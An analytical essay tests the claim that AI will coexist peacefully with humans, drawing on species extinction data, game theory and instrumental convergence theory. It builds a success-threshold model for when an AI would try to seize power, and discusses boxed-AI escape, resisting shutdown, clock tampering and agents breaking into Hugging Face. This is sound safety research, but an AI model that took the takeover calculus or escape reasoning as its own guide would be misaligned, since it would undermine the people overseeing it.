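He accepts that an AI could still cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. He even suggests that an AI that enjoyed human suffering would be so horrifying that it might justify expensive precautions, however unlikely it was. His claim is about which outcomes are likely, so how he counts them matters.

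### Counting peaceful relations

Brennan-Marquez argues that peaceful outcomes are the norm, noting that humans avoid or ignore vastly more sea species than all the mammal species they have ever dealt with. This is true, but such a count would look reassuring in almost any world. A million species form about 500 billion pairs. If one species exterminated half of the others, only about 500,000 of those pairs, or one in a million, would have ended in catastrophe.

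We need a narrower count of what happens to existing species when a much more capable one arrives. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such estimates as starting points for forecasting the effects of AI, but they vary enormously.

| What went extinct, or may do | Share |
|---|---|
| Genera of large animals, soon after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals, soon after humans arrived | 50% |
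| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over the eight great apes | 6% |
| Island bird species, for each mammal predator introduced | 0.6% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over 450 primates | 0.1% |
| Island bird species, for each mammal herbivore introduced | 0% |

Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape or primate that has exterminated anything, so the two averages are the figure for humans divided by the number of great ape species or primate species. Whether the risk is 50% or 0.1% then depends on whether an AI would be more like the first humans or a typical new primate. The higher figures are also uncertain because a changing climate, rather than the newly arrived people, may have killed off some of the large animals.

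The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives some support to the lower figures. It argues that comparing AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to chimpanzees relies on a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, and despite their intelligence they neither control these animals nor stay safe from them. Freitas-Groff quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

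One way to repair the first premise is to count only cases in which a far more capable species arrives and wants some of what the others need. Extinction is still not the usual result in these cases, since only the figure for genera of large animals exceeds one half, but the repaired premise is much less comforting than the original. From all his comparisons, including some with earlier technologies and other threats, Freitas-Groff derives a starting estimate that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He describes the exercise as rough and open to adjustment.

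Extinction is also the wrong measure of whether an AI would seize power. Chickens are in no danger of extinction, but people decide nearly everything that happens to them. Brennan-Marquez treats domestication as a kind of mutual benefit and says an AI might in some sense "farm" humans. He doubts that this would have to be catastrophic, since Bengal cats seem better off now that they no longer need to search for food. Even if he is right about the cats, an AI that kept people as people keep cats would already have taken power from them, so this outcome cannot count against the prediction that AI would seek power. Freitas-Groff likewise gives a range of 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, well above his range for extinction.

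### Harm through indifference

Indifference is harmless to plankton mainly because people seldom want what plankton need. A farmer who clears a forest to plant crops has nothing against the beetles in it, but still destroys their home. Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can do this kind of damage, and gives the plants and animals of the rainforest as his own example.

The Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's record of how close species are to extinction, shows how common such damage is. Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reported in July that almost 50,000 of the 175,909 species on the list were threatened, and that five marsupials were now confirmed extinct. By December the number of threatened species had reached 50,633, or 28% of those assessed, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje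 porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). Some of this increase comes from biologists assessing more species, and a threatened species may well survive. But the main causes are the loss of natural habitats and changes in marine ecosystems, neither of which requires hostility.

A species' defences may do little to protect it from humans. The Namibian's *Species’ ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction* (2026) describes how human activities are overwhelming the strategies that let life spread across the planet. An animal that evolved to cope with predators or drought has no defence against losing its entire habitat.

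Some species have also recovered. The sei whale and the Arabian oryx are no longer endangered, as Euronews' *La ballena sei y el orix árabe salen del peligro de extinción* (2026) reported. But they recovered because people made an effort to save them. Their recovery is evidence that even a little concern from the stronger party can be enough when sparing the weaker one requires little sacrifice. This is a better argument than the one from plankton, but it requires the AI to care about humans at least slightly.

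Without such concern, the outcome depends entirely on what the AI wants, as Brennan-Marquez acknowledges. He says that an AI determined to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilisation, while one that wanted to make its own kind of art or to master the game of Go exhaustively would hardly affect us. Go is a poor example because it has far more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an AI that wanted to master it exhaustively could always use more chips and electricity. Its goal would have nothing to do with humans, but it would still have a use for what they own. An AI content to play Go fairly well would be a better example, because it could stop wanting more resources.

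*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, compares AI to an invasive species rather than a predator. Predators and prey live in different ways, and predators need their prey to survive. Companies design AI to do human work, which puts it in direct competition with us. The paper notes that native species facing a superior competitor tend to end up with a smaller role, if they survive.

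The figures for invasive mammals in Freitas-Groff's list, all 0.6% or less, are averages over all the birds on an island, including those that the newcomer neither eats nor competes with. Such low figures seem to count against this comparison, but they are weak evidence about a species whose whole niche the newcomer takes over. I expect the risk to such a species to be higher, though we can't work out how much higher from these figures.

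### Retaliation and the game of Chicken

The second premise is that destroying a rival is usually not worth the losses. Brennan-Marquez argues that victims retaliate or resist in secret, and that desperate people can do a surprising amount of harm to a much stronger enemy. Each further step towards destroying them therefore tends to bring heavier losses than the last, and a powerful group that foresees this may prefer to share resources or look for them elsewhere.

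Steve Phelps, a computer scientist, offered a game-theoretic version of this argument in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He complained that people who expect the more intelligent side to win often reason from chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Most real interactions are repeated, and both sides can gain or both can lose.

Suppose that cooperating is worth 3 a year to each of two parties. One of them can grab 5 this year instead, but the other will retaliate and hold it to 1 a year from then on. Over ten years, cooperating brings 30 and grabbing brings 5 + 9 = 14, so even a selfish party should cooperate. If the victim cannot retaliate, though, the first party can take 5 every year and end up with 50. The interaction is still repeated and not zero-sum, but the first party no longer has a selfish reason for restraint.

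Phelps's other point concerns Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game when the harm from injury is greater than the value of the prize. Take a prize of 4 and an injury of 10, as before. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other can drive on and expect −3, or swerve and get 0. However clever the second driver is, swerving is the best choice, and the first driver gets 4. Phelps concluded that a simple player can beat a smart one, and that giving up options can be an advantage, whereas people who worry about power-seeking expect an AI to keep as many options open as it can. He mentioned similar Cold War arguments for automating nuclear retaliation. Striking back gains nothing once an attack has happened, so an enemy may not believe the threat if someone can still call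 it off.

Humans might protect themselves in this way, for example by arranging for data centres to shut down automatically if an AI tries to take over. But this works only if the AI believes in the arrangement, can't disable it, and would lose more from a collision than it would gain from the prize. If it would lose less, driving on is better for it than swerving, as it was for the Hawks, and the human commitment merely guarantees a crash. An AI could also commit itself first, which would give humans good reason to swerve and let the AI get what it wanted without a fight.

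The same weakness affects Brennan-Marquez's version. He says the downsides of destruction keep growing "up until the point of completion", but an attacker able to finish quickly might avoid most of that growth. Chimpanzees kill their neighbours mostly when they greatly outnumber them and so face little risk of injury. Bengio and colleagues make the corresponding point about AI. They argue that two nuclear-armed countries can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but not if one finds a way to win with near certainty. Similarly, they expect that a self-preserving AI might make a mutually beneficial deal with humans while weak and keep to it only until it could take over.

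The premise holds up well if we limit it to parties that can seriously hurt each other. It then explains why gangs divide up territory and why evenly armed states hesitate to fight. It would probably also apply to early AI systems that people could still shut down. But it gives no reason to expect restraint from an AI that humans could no longer hurt.

### What greater capability changes

Brennan-Marquez anticipates this objection with his third premise. An AI that could easily destroy humans could also easily avoid them or work with them, so he thinks we cannot predict from its capability alone which it would choose. He imagines that people suddenly acquire a device that kills whole schools of jellyfish at once. They might use it to exterminate jellyfish, but if it also let each diver deal with the few jellyfish that got in the way, they would probably do that instead.

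This is right about jellyfish because a diver gets the same benefit, a safe swim, from either method. The better method is then the one with less effort and risk, and reducing these by the same proportion for both methods doesn't change which one that is. But destroying a rival often brings more than avoiding it does, such as the whole of a resource instead of part of it. Greater capability can then change which option is better, as in this invented example, where it cuts the effort and risk of every option by 90%.

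| Option | Benefit | Cost before | Net before | Cost after | Net after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| **Avoid** | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 39 |
| **Destroy** | 100 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 92 |

Destruction goes from the worst option to the best, even though the costs of every option fall by the same proportion. The ranking changes well before costs have fallen by 90%. If *k* is the fraction of the original costs that remains, destroying beats cooperating when 100 − 80*k* is greater than 50 − 5*k*, which is true when *k* is below two-thirds. As costs approach zero, the best option is the one with the largest benefit.

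Something like this happened with smallpox. For most of history people could only try to avoid the disease or live with it. Vaccination made it easier to avoid but also possible to eradicate, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Eradicating it once removed the need to keep vaccinating people forever. The comparison with humans is limited because a virus has no goals and nothing to offer in return, but the case shows that more capable agents sometimes stop avoiding a threat and remove it.

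The best way to repair the third premise is to add that capability raises the benefits of peace as well as lowering its costs. If the AI in the table could find a new source of energy that made avoidance worth 95 instead of 40, it would net 94 by avoiding humans and only 92 by destroying them. Brennan-Marquez similarly suggests that an AI in need of energy might invent a better way to collect it instead of seizing the power grid. Cooperation could also become more valuable if humans and AI found more ways to trade.

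But greater capability can also reduce what humans have to offer. The bees would face this problem if someone invented a cheaper way to pollinate crops. Humans also cannot count on natural selection among AI systems to protect them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models the two populations together, points out that selection may favour too little alignment with humans to sustain the human population.

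*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful and describes mutual benefit as "neither unconditional harmony nor inevitable domination". Varying the model's settings showed that the terms for mutual benefit had the most influence on whether the two sides coexisted or one dominated, while conflict arising from inequality between them did most to increase the burden of conflict. These results help identify what to study, but the people who build such a model choose how much each side needs the other, and nobody yet knows the right values for advanced AI.

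### From other species to AI

The last step relies on a view about the burden of proof. Brennan-Marquez thinks we should expect relations with AI to follow the past pattern unless we have a reason to think otherwise, and that greater capability is not such a reason. He grants that an AI would have different needs from an animal, since it would not need food or sleep, and that it would develop in a very different environment. But he replies that, whatever the agents are made of, mutual benefit requires only that some of their goals converge, and avoidance requires only that it leave them better off than fighting would.

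That reply shows that peace with AI is possible, which few people deny, but not that it would be as common as peace between humans and plankton has been. Large animals fared much worse than plankton when humans spread across the world, and which of them we would resemble depends on what the AI needs and whether we could resist it.

Another dispute is whether AI would be a break with the past at all. Several replies to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggest that humans pulled ahead of other apes more by accumulating knowledge over generations than by being individually cleverer. On this view, the other great apes are poor guides to AI, which can absorb far more text than any person and make copies of itself. One commenter instead argued that humans already accumulate knowledge, so AI could only do it faster, and the gap between AI and humans would not be like the gap between humans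 and chimpanzees. The post's author thought the question was open and had seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that such a gap would appear. But speed might matter a great deal, because a group that made a century's progress in a year would soon have weapons and tools that its neighbours could not match, even if both learned in the same way.

The number of AI systems also matters. A bee species has to survive alongside one human species, whereas people may have to live with many different AIs. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real systems would not be independent, since many would be copies or have similar training, and some might help people stop the others. But a low risk from each system does not by itself make the total risk low.

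The argument still has some force if it relies on the conditions behind the past pattern instead of the overall average. An AI would have good reason to live peacefully with humans if it needed their help, could get nearly everything it wanted elsewhere, or was likely to lose badly in a fight. This version keeps what is most convincing in the examples of the bees, the jellyfish and the gangs. But it no longer supports Brennan-Marquez's conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely, because it leaves open how often a powerful, misaligned AI would meet any of these conditions.

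## What instrumental convergence claims, and how strongly

Brennan-Marquez drew a broader conclusion than the examples supported, and defenders of instrumental convergence may have made the same mistake. Animals' restraint counts against the thesis only on its unconditional reading, in which intelligent agents seek power no matter how much they lose by it. Most of what defenders wrote fits the weaker, conditional reading, although some of their best-known sentences sound like the stronger one.

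### Drives that a system can ignore

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to develop drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which need not involve any urge.

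He often put the point more dramatically. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he told AI researchers that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to try to keep its goals unchanged. The exceptions he discussed were strange, such as a system whose goal is to have a different goal, or one so short of storage that it deletes parts of its goal it never expects to need. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists similar exceptions to the drives in general, including an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that destroys itself to make way for a more capable AI with the same goals.

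Both lists omit a more ordinary exception. An agent with a normal goal might leave a useful resource alone because it would lose more than it gained by taking it. This omission may have led some readers to think that the drives operate regardless of such losses.

Elsewhere Omohundro did consider what an agent stands to lose. He later wrote that a system does not have to obey its drives, but will do worse if it ignores them. A chess program could turn down a faster computer, for instance, but it would then play worse chess. He also expected an agent that wanted someone else's resources to trade, manipulate, steal or dominate depending on how strong it thought the owner was. Two agents that could not overpower each other would both lose by fighting, so he predicted that they would seek peace. Stags behave roughly as he described when they roar at each other before deciding whether to fight.

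Omohundro's safety proposals also assume that agents weigh the consequences of seeking power, since punishment would not deter an agent that sought it regardless. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) pointed out that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. He recommended a similar system for machines, as well as giving them cooperative goals.

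On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro summarised each drive in a single sentence. One is that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. He applied the same reasoning to companies, insect hives and bacteria. On his account, the thesis also applies to sunbirds and stags, so their behaviour can count for or against it.

### Bostrom's tax return

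The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals in many situations, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Just before this, he made the stronger claim that almost any intelligent agent was likely to do so. He did not specify in either sentence how much an agent would give up for these things.

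Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is useful to people with very different aims because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with most of them. We would not normally say that people have a drive to file, and if a government abolished tax returns, people would stop filing them and would not miss it. Aggression would work differently if, as the ethologist Konrad Lorenz believed, it built up inside an animal until something released it.

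In the rest of the paper, Bostrom often qualifies his claims by noting drawbacks. He expected agents to value intelligence, but noted that it takes time, effort and storage, so an agent with reliable expert advice might prefer less of it. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent also has to obtain better technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has.

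Bostrom's strongest claims about resources concern a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition. Such an agent could send self-copying probes to other stars, and reaching each further star would take so few resources that even a small benefit would justify the trip. He argued that this could apply even to an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips. It could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as the checks had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do.

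Bostrom's picture of unlimited expansion depends on expansion taking few resources and meeting no opposition. An agent that lacks the technology to expand this easily, or that faces competitors of similar power, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the investment. Bostrom added that we do not fully understand how several superintelligent agents would deal with each other, and that this might lead to important qualifications.

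The paper's conclusion also makes peace depend on payoffs. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this helped it calculate more digits. If destroying humanity would help it calculate more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom meant this as a warning against relying on an AI's self-interest to keep it well behaved. It is also a clear statement of the conditional reading, because the AI's behaviour changes with its situation while its goal stays the same.

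### Who holds the unconditional reading

Some critics have nonetheless taken the thesis to be unconditional. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore complained of "categorical statements" about what future AI will do, and thought Omohundro was convinced that a "Gobbling Psychopath AI" was inevitable. The passage he quoted predicts that an AI will resist shutdown and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, but it begins with the words "Without special precautions".

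Loosemore's main objection was to the assumed design of the AI and had little to do with costs. He argued that only a rigid, logic-based AI that never doubts its own conclusions would behave this way, and that nobody had come close to building a generally intelligent system of that type.

Another strong claim is that convergence comes from reality itself, or from the space of possible plans, whatever goes on inside the AI. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues instead that convergence depends on how the AI chooses its actions. Someone who accepted the strong claim could still agree that many plans for gaining power have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

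Defenders of the thesis usually leave room for costs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) quotes a typical statement by Carlsmith that an AI with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain and keep power, "other things equal". That condition is not met when an attempt to do so would probably fail and lead to the AI's destruction.

The unconditional reading therefore seems to have no prominent defender. It probably comes from short, vivid versions of the thesis, such as the chess robot that steals, in which the qualifications are easy to miss. Critics are not entirely to blame for this reading, since Omohundro told an audience that the robot would steal and did not add that it would first consider whether stealing was worthwhile.

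On the conditional reading, however, the thesis may rule out very little, because it fits both an agent that seizes power and one that leaves it alone. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, warned that the thesis becomes true by definition if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up. To avoid this, the thesis has to predict that agents with very different goals will all seek power more when it becomes easier to get or more useful to them.

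### From useful to catastrophic

Even an agent that responds to payoffs might never want to disempower anyone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asks how strong the instrumental convergence thesis would have to be to support fears of an AI takeover. He separates three claims that its defenders often treat as one.

| Claim | Content | What it needs |
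|---|---|---|
| **Goal realization** | Power and a few other things would help achieve a wide range of goals | Facts about which means serve which ends |
| **Goal pursuit** | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things | Agents that act on their goals and have no other goals that outweigh the benefit |
| **Catastrophic goal pursuit** | These agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded | Agents that want that much power and care too little about the consequences for people |

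Thorstad illustrates the gap between goal realization and goal pursuit with the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Far fewer people would rob a bank than would like more money, and fewer still want to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

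This restraint differs from a stag's. The stag backs down because he would probably get hurt, and if he were much stronger, he would stay and take the harem. Thorstad leaves the bank alone even when he faces no risk. The conditional reading allows for both, since an agent judges its alternatives by everything it values, but only Thorstad's kind of restraint would last if the agent became much stronger. To predict what a very powerful AI would do, we therefore need to know what it values as well as what it could do at little risk to itself.

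A similar disagreement arose much earlier. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's forecast, accepts that AI systems could develop the drives he predicted but finds less support for the claim that they very likely would. It offers humans as possible counterexamples, since many people reject high-powered careers and few work hard at becoming more rational. A commenter replied that giving up something useful for something you want for its own sake is not a counterexample. Spending your savings on a trip to Tahiti, for example, doesn't show that money is useless to you.

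The commenter is right about goal realization, because a career can be useful to someone who turns it down. But the reply does not defend the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit. If most agents preferred something else to enormous power, few would seek it, however useful it might be.

Defenders usually fill this gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment would not be enough, since an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to humanity. The argument works only if AI systems place far too little value on human control, or value something else so much that it outweighs everything. He discusses Stuart Russell's example of an AI that gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials and cure cancer quickly. When Thorstad put a similar case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused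 and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is good evidence that a language model understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what it would do during a difficult task. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained what was wrong with hacking. Thorstad's stronger point is that the standard examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys instead of using them to open chests, are far less extreme than catastrophic goal pursuit and often involve very simple systems.

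### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis mathematically, and several later theorems build on theirs. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It values a reward *t* steps in the future at γ*ᵗ* times its full amount, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In Thorstad's presentation, the power of a state *s* is

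Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[B(*s*) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now. B(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from now on, including R(*s*). E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent can move from *s* to any of *n* other states and stay there, and each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The power of *s* is then the average value of the highest of the *n* rewards, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). With nine states to choose from, the power is 0.9. Shutdown leaves the agent with one state and a power of 0.5. Going from 9 options to 99 raises power only from 0.9 to 0.99, so an agent that already has many options may have little reason to make sacrifices for more.

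Turner and colleagues proved two main results. If one state offers the same pattern of options as another, and possibly more, it has at least as much power for most sets of rewards. Moving towards the larger set of options rather than the smaller one also tends to be optimal, provided that each move leads to places the agent could not otherwise reach. "Most" here compares how many arrangements favour each move when the same rewards are swapped between the states in every possible way. If an agent can settle in any of ten states with different rewards, and one is shutdown, shutdown is best in only a tenth of the arrangements.

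The results do not generally cover a gamble for power. An agent that keeps the peace may be sure of reaching certain states, whereas one that tries to take over might fail and be shut down. Trying to take over then does not offer every possible future that keeping the peace does, so the theorems cannot rank the two choices.

Thorstad has three further objections. First, he points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, since an AI might avoid shutdown by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Second, Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Third, an agent could seek power, in their sense of the word, in order to save the whales.

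His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most sets of rewards favour going there, which would make dangerous AI very easy to prevent. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on counting states. The objection seems right, because a modeller can divide the same future into one state or a thousand.

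Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about an agent's actual rewards by swapping them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if those two values were swapped, but his upbringing made the swapped values unlikely. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than others. This weakens the theorems as forecasts, although training could also make power-seeking more common than we would expect from the count if developers reward systems for getting difficult things done.

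Gallow's results are more modest. According to Thorstad, he also found that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent has to choose between one outcome and a later choice between two others. If its preferences are random, it will choose to wait two times out of three. But Gallow argued that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. A preference for having options also doesn't imply a preference for making them as secure as possible. For example, someone may move to a town because it has more restaurants without doing anything to keep them open.

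Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, and assumes that we know nothing about its goals except that it has some. The agent is then more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, and almost certain to choose it if it offers more in every direction. But most choices in practice close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict every choice.

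His proof compares two kinds of influence over a set of outcomes. With ten outcomes, the first lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and nine at 0. The table shows the value each agent can expect.

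| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please** | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| **Hard to please** | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so we cannot say which position an agent would prefer without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, since such power would give it both kinds of influence.

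### Power without aggression

None of these definitions of power refers to fighting. Aggression means attacking or threatening someone. Seeking power means trying to become able to bring about more outcomes, and disempowering others means reducing what they can bring about. A sunbird that chases a rival from its flowers does all three on a small scale, but an action often does only one or two of them. An AI that found a better way to use its own computers would gain power without attacking or disempowering anyone. A company that bought up most of the world's computer chips would leave its competitors with less power without threatening anyone. A cornered animal that bites a predator and escapes has been aggressive without gaining power.

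Tarsney uses an example about pizza to show that power need not come at anyone else's expense. A group of friends all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any other toppings one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer to each other, one person could be sure of getting their way only if the others were unable to stop them. In that situation, anyone who seeks power also seeks, to some extent, to disempower the rest. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

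An AI that wants to keep running clearly conflicts with people who may want to switch it off. If people are certain they can stop it, it cannot be certain it can continue. Both sides have more room to gain when they want resources, since an AI may be able to find new ones.

A stag can beat a rival by roaring instead of fighting. Similarly, an AI might avoid every fight and still leave people with very little control over their future. Evidence that animals avoid damaging fights therefore bears more directly on whether an AI would attack us than on whether it would seek power by other means.

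## When seizing power pays

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected an agent's treatment of others to depend on what it could gain or lose, but they left the comparison informal. Shulman (2010) made it central to his argument in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argued that the likelihood of aggression by powerful AI systems that are indifferent to humans depends mainly on what they expect from cooperating, compared with what they would get from successful and failed aggression.

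In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon gave the example of an AI confined to a box. The AI thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward, which her slide showed as a lollipop. The AI would rather have the universe, but the lollipop is more certain. Salamon said it will try to escape if and only if the expected value of trying is greater than that of cooperating.

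Stated exactly, the conditional reading is that an agent tries to seize power when it judges that its best plan for doing so has a higher expected value than its best peaceful alternative. That alternative could be any of the outcomes Brennan-Marquez describes, such as trading with humans or keeping out of their way.

### Which agents the rule applies to

An agent has to be able to make this comparison and act on it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) lists six conditions an AI would have to meet before it could rationally try to take over the world.

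Four of these conditions concern planning. The AI must be able to find plans, choose between them and carry them out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must also come from such a plan. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan even if it doesn't choose its own words by predicting their effects. The AI must also stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Finally, it must think of taking over. A sociopath with no sense of guilt might profit from robbing an elderly neighbour but never consider it.

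The remaining two conditions concern the AI's goals. The AI must care about causing some outcome in the world, because otherwise it has no use for power as a means. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead that a takeover could succeed and then help bring them about. A takeover won't help an AI fetch coffee within five minutes if the takeover itself would take longer than that.

Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that existing AI agents already met many of these conditions, and that developers would probably build agents that met all of them or came close, because such agents are useful. He was less sure about the time horizon, because many tasks people want done are short, though some, such as managing a retirement portfolio, are not. Salamon suggested building an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, but she cautioned that if the AI measures time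 by a clock, it may tamper with the clock.

### Five factors in the choice

An AI that meets all six conditions still needs a reason to prefer seizing power. Carlsmith's 2025 essay compares such an AI to an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system to steal money. The table applies his five factors to her case and shows where each one fits in the rule that follows.

| Factor | What it measures | For the employee | Place in the rule |
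|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction** | The value of the best peaceful alternative | How good her job and salary are | N |
| **Ambition** | The value of having power, leaving aside how the agent got it | How much she wants the money | Raises S |
| **Inhibition** | Dislike of what the agent would have to do on the way | Her qualms about hacking and stealing | Lowers S |
| **Chance of success** | The agent's own estimate | How likely she thinks she is to get away with it | *p* |
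| **Aversion to failure** | How bad a failed attempt would be | Losing her job and going to prison | Lowers F |

Carlsmith said some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. One part of an AI's motivation may give it some incentive to seek power, but whether it does so depends on all its motives and options together.

Whether an agent wants to seize power depends on what kind of takeover is available. Carlsmith imagines someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Even if that person had no objection to killing, they might not want the wasteland. Similarly, an AI that needed allies with different goals would have to share power with them afterwards, so success would be worth less to it than if it could act alone.

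Even a successful takeover may lose an AI something it would have had by staying peaceful. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check and recheck that they had made the paperclip, but it would take them away from home for a month. They would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

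### The success threshold

Let S be the value of a successful attempt, after deducting whatever the agent dislikes doing on the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, N the value of the best peaceful alternative, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile when

*p*S + (1 − *p*)F > N.

Subtracting F from both sides gives *p*(S − F) > N − F. As long as success is better than failure, we can divide by S − F:

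*p* > (N − F)/(S − F).

The right-hand side is the success threshold, the chance of success at which an attempt to seize power is exactly as good as the best peaceful alternative. The attempt is better if its chance of success is higher than that. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the agent's circumstances and values.

| Case | S | F | N | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
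| **Better peaceful alternative** | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| **Milder failure** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
| **Stronger inhibition** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 75% |

An AI with Salamon's 80% chance of escape would make the attempt in every case except the one with the better peaceful alternative.

The threshold depends only on where N lies between F and S. Multiplying all three by a thousand leaves it unchanged, so an AI that wants everything more intensely is no more likely to seize power. We can think of the attempt as a bet in which the agent risks N − F to gain S − N. In the starting case it risks 0.6 to gain 0.4. With the better alternative it risks 0.9 to gain 0.1, so it needs odds of nine to one in its favour.

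The threshold falls to 20% when failure is milder because the agent then risks only 0.1. This might describe an AI that expects people to return it to nearly the same work if they catch it. A good peaceful alternative therefore restrains an agent only if a failed attempt would take that alternative away. If N and F are both 0.9, the agent is very well off but would lose nothing by failing, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

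At the other extreme, if N is at least as large as S, no chance of success is high enough. Thorstad, for example, would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because his objections to robbery bring S below N.

Inhibition may lower the value of failure as well as the value of success, for example if the agent dislikes lying and has to lie whether or not the plan works. In the last row of the table, reducing F from 0 to −0.2 raises the threshold from 75% to 80%.

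The agent may also find another plan that it minds less. Suppose N is 0.6 and F is 0. A violent plan has a 90% chance of success, but the agent's dislike of violence lowers S to 0.5, so the plan is worth only 0.45, which is less than N. A quieter plan with a 70% chance of success and an S of 0.95 is worth 0.665, so the agent should choose it over keeping the peace. An AI that refuses one harmful plan is therefore not necessarily safe, because it may accept another, and a more capable AI will usually have more plans to choose from.

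### Likely winners and desperate gamblers

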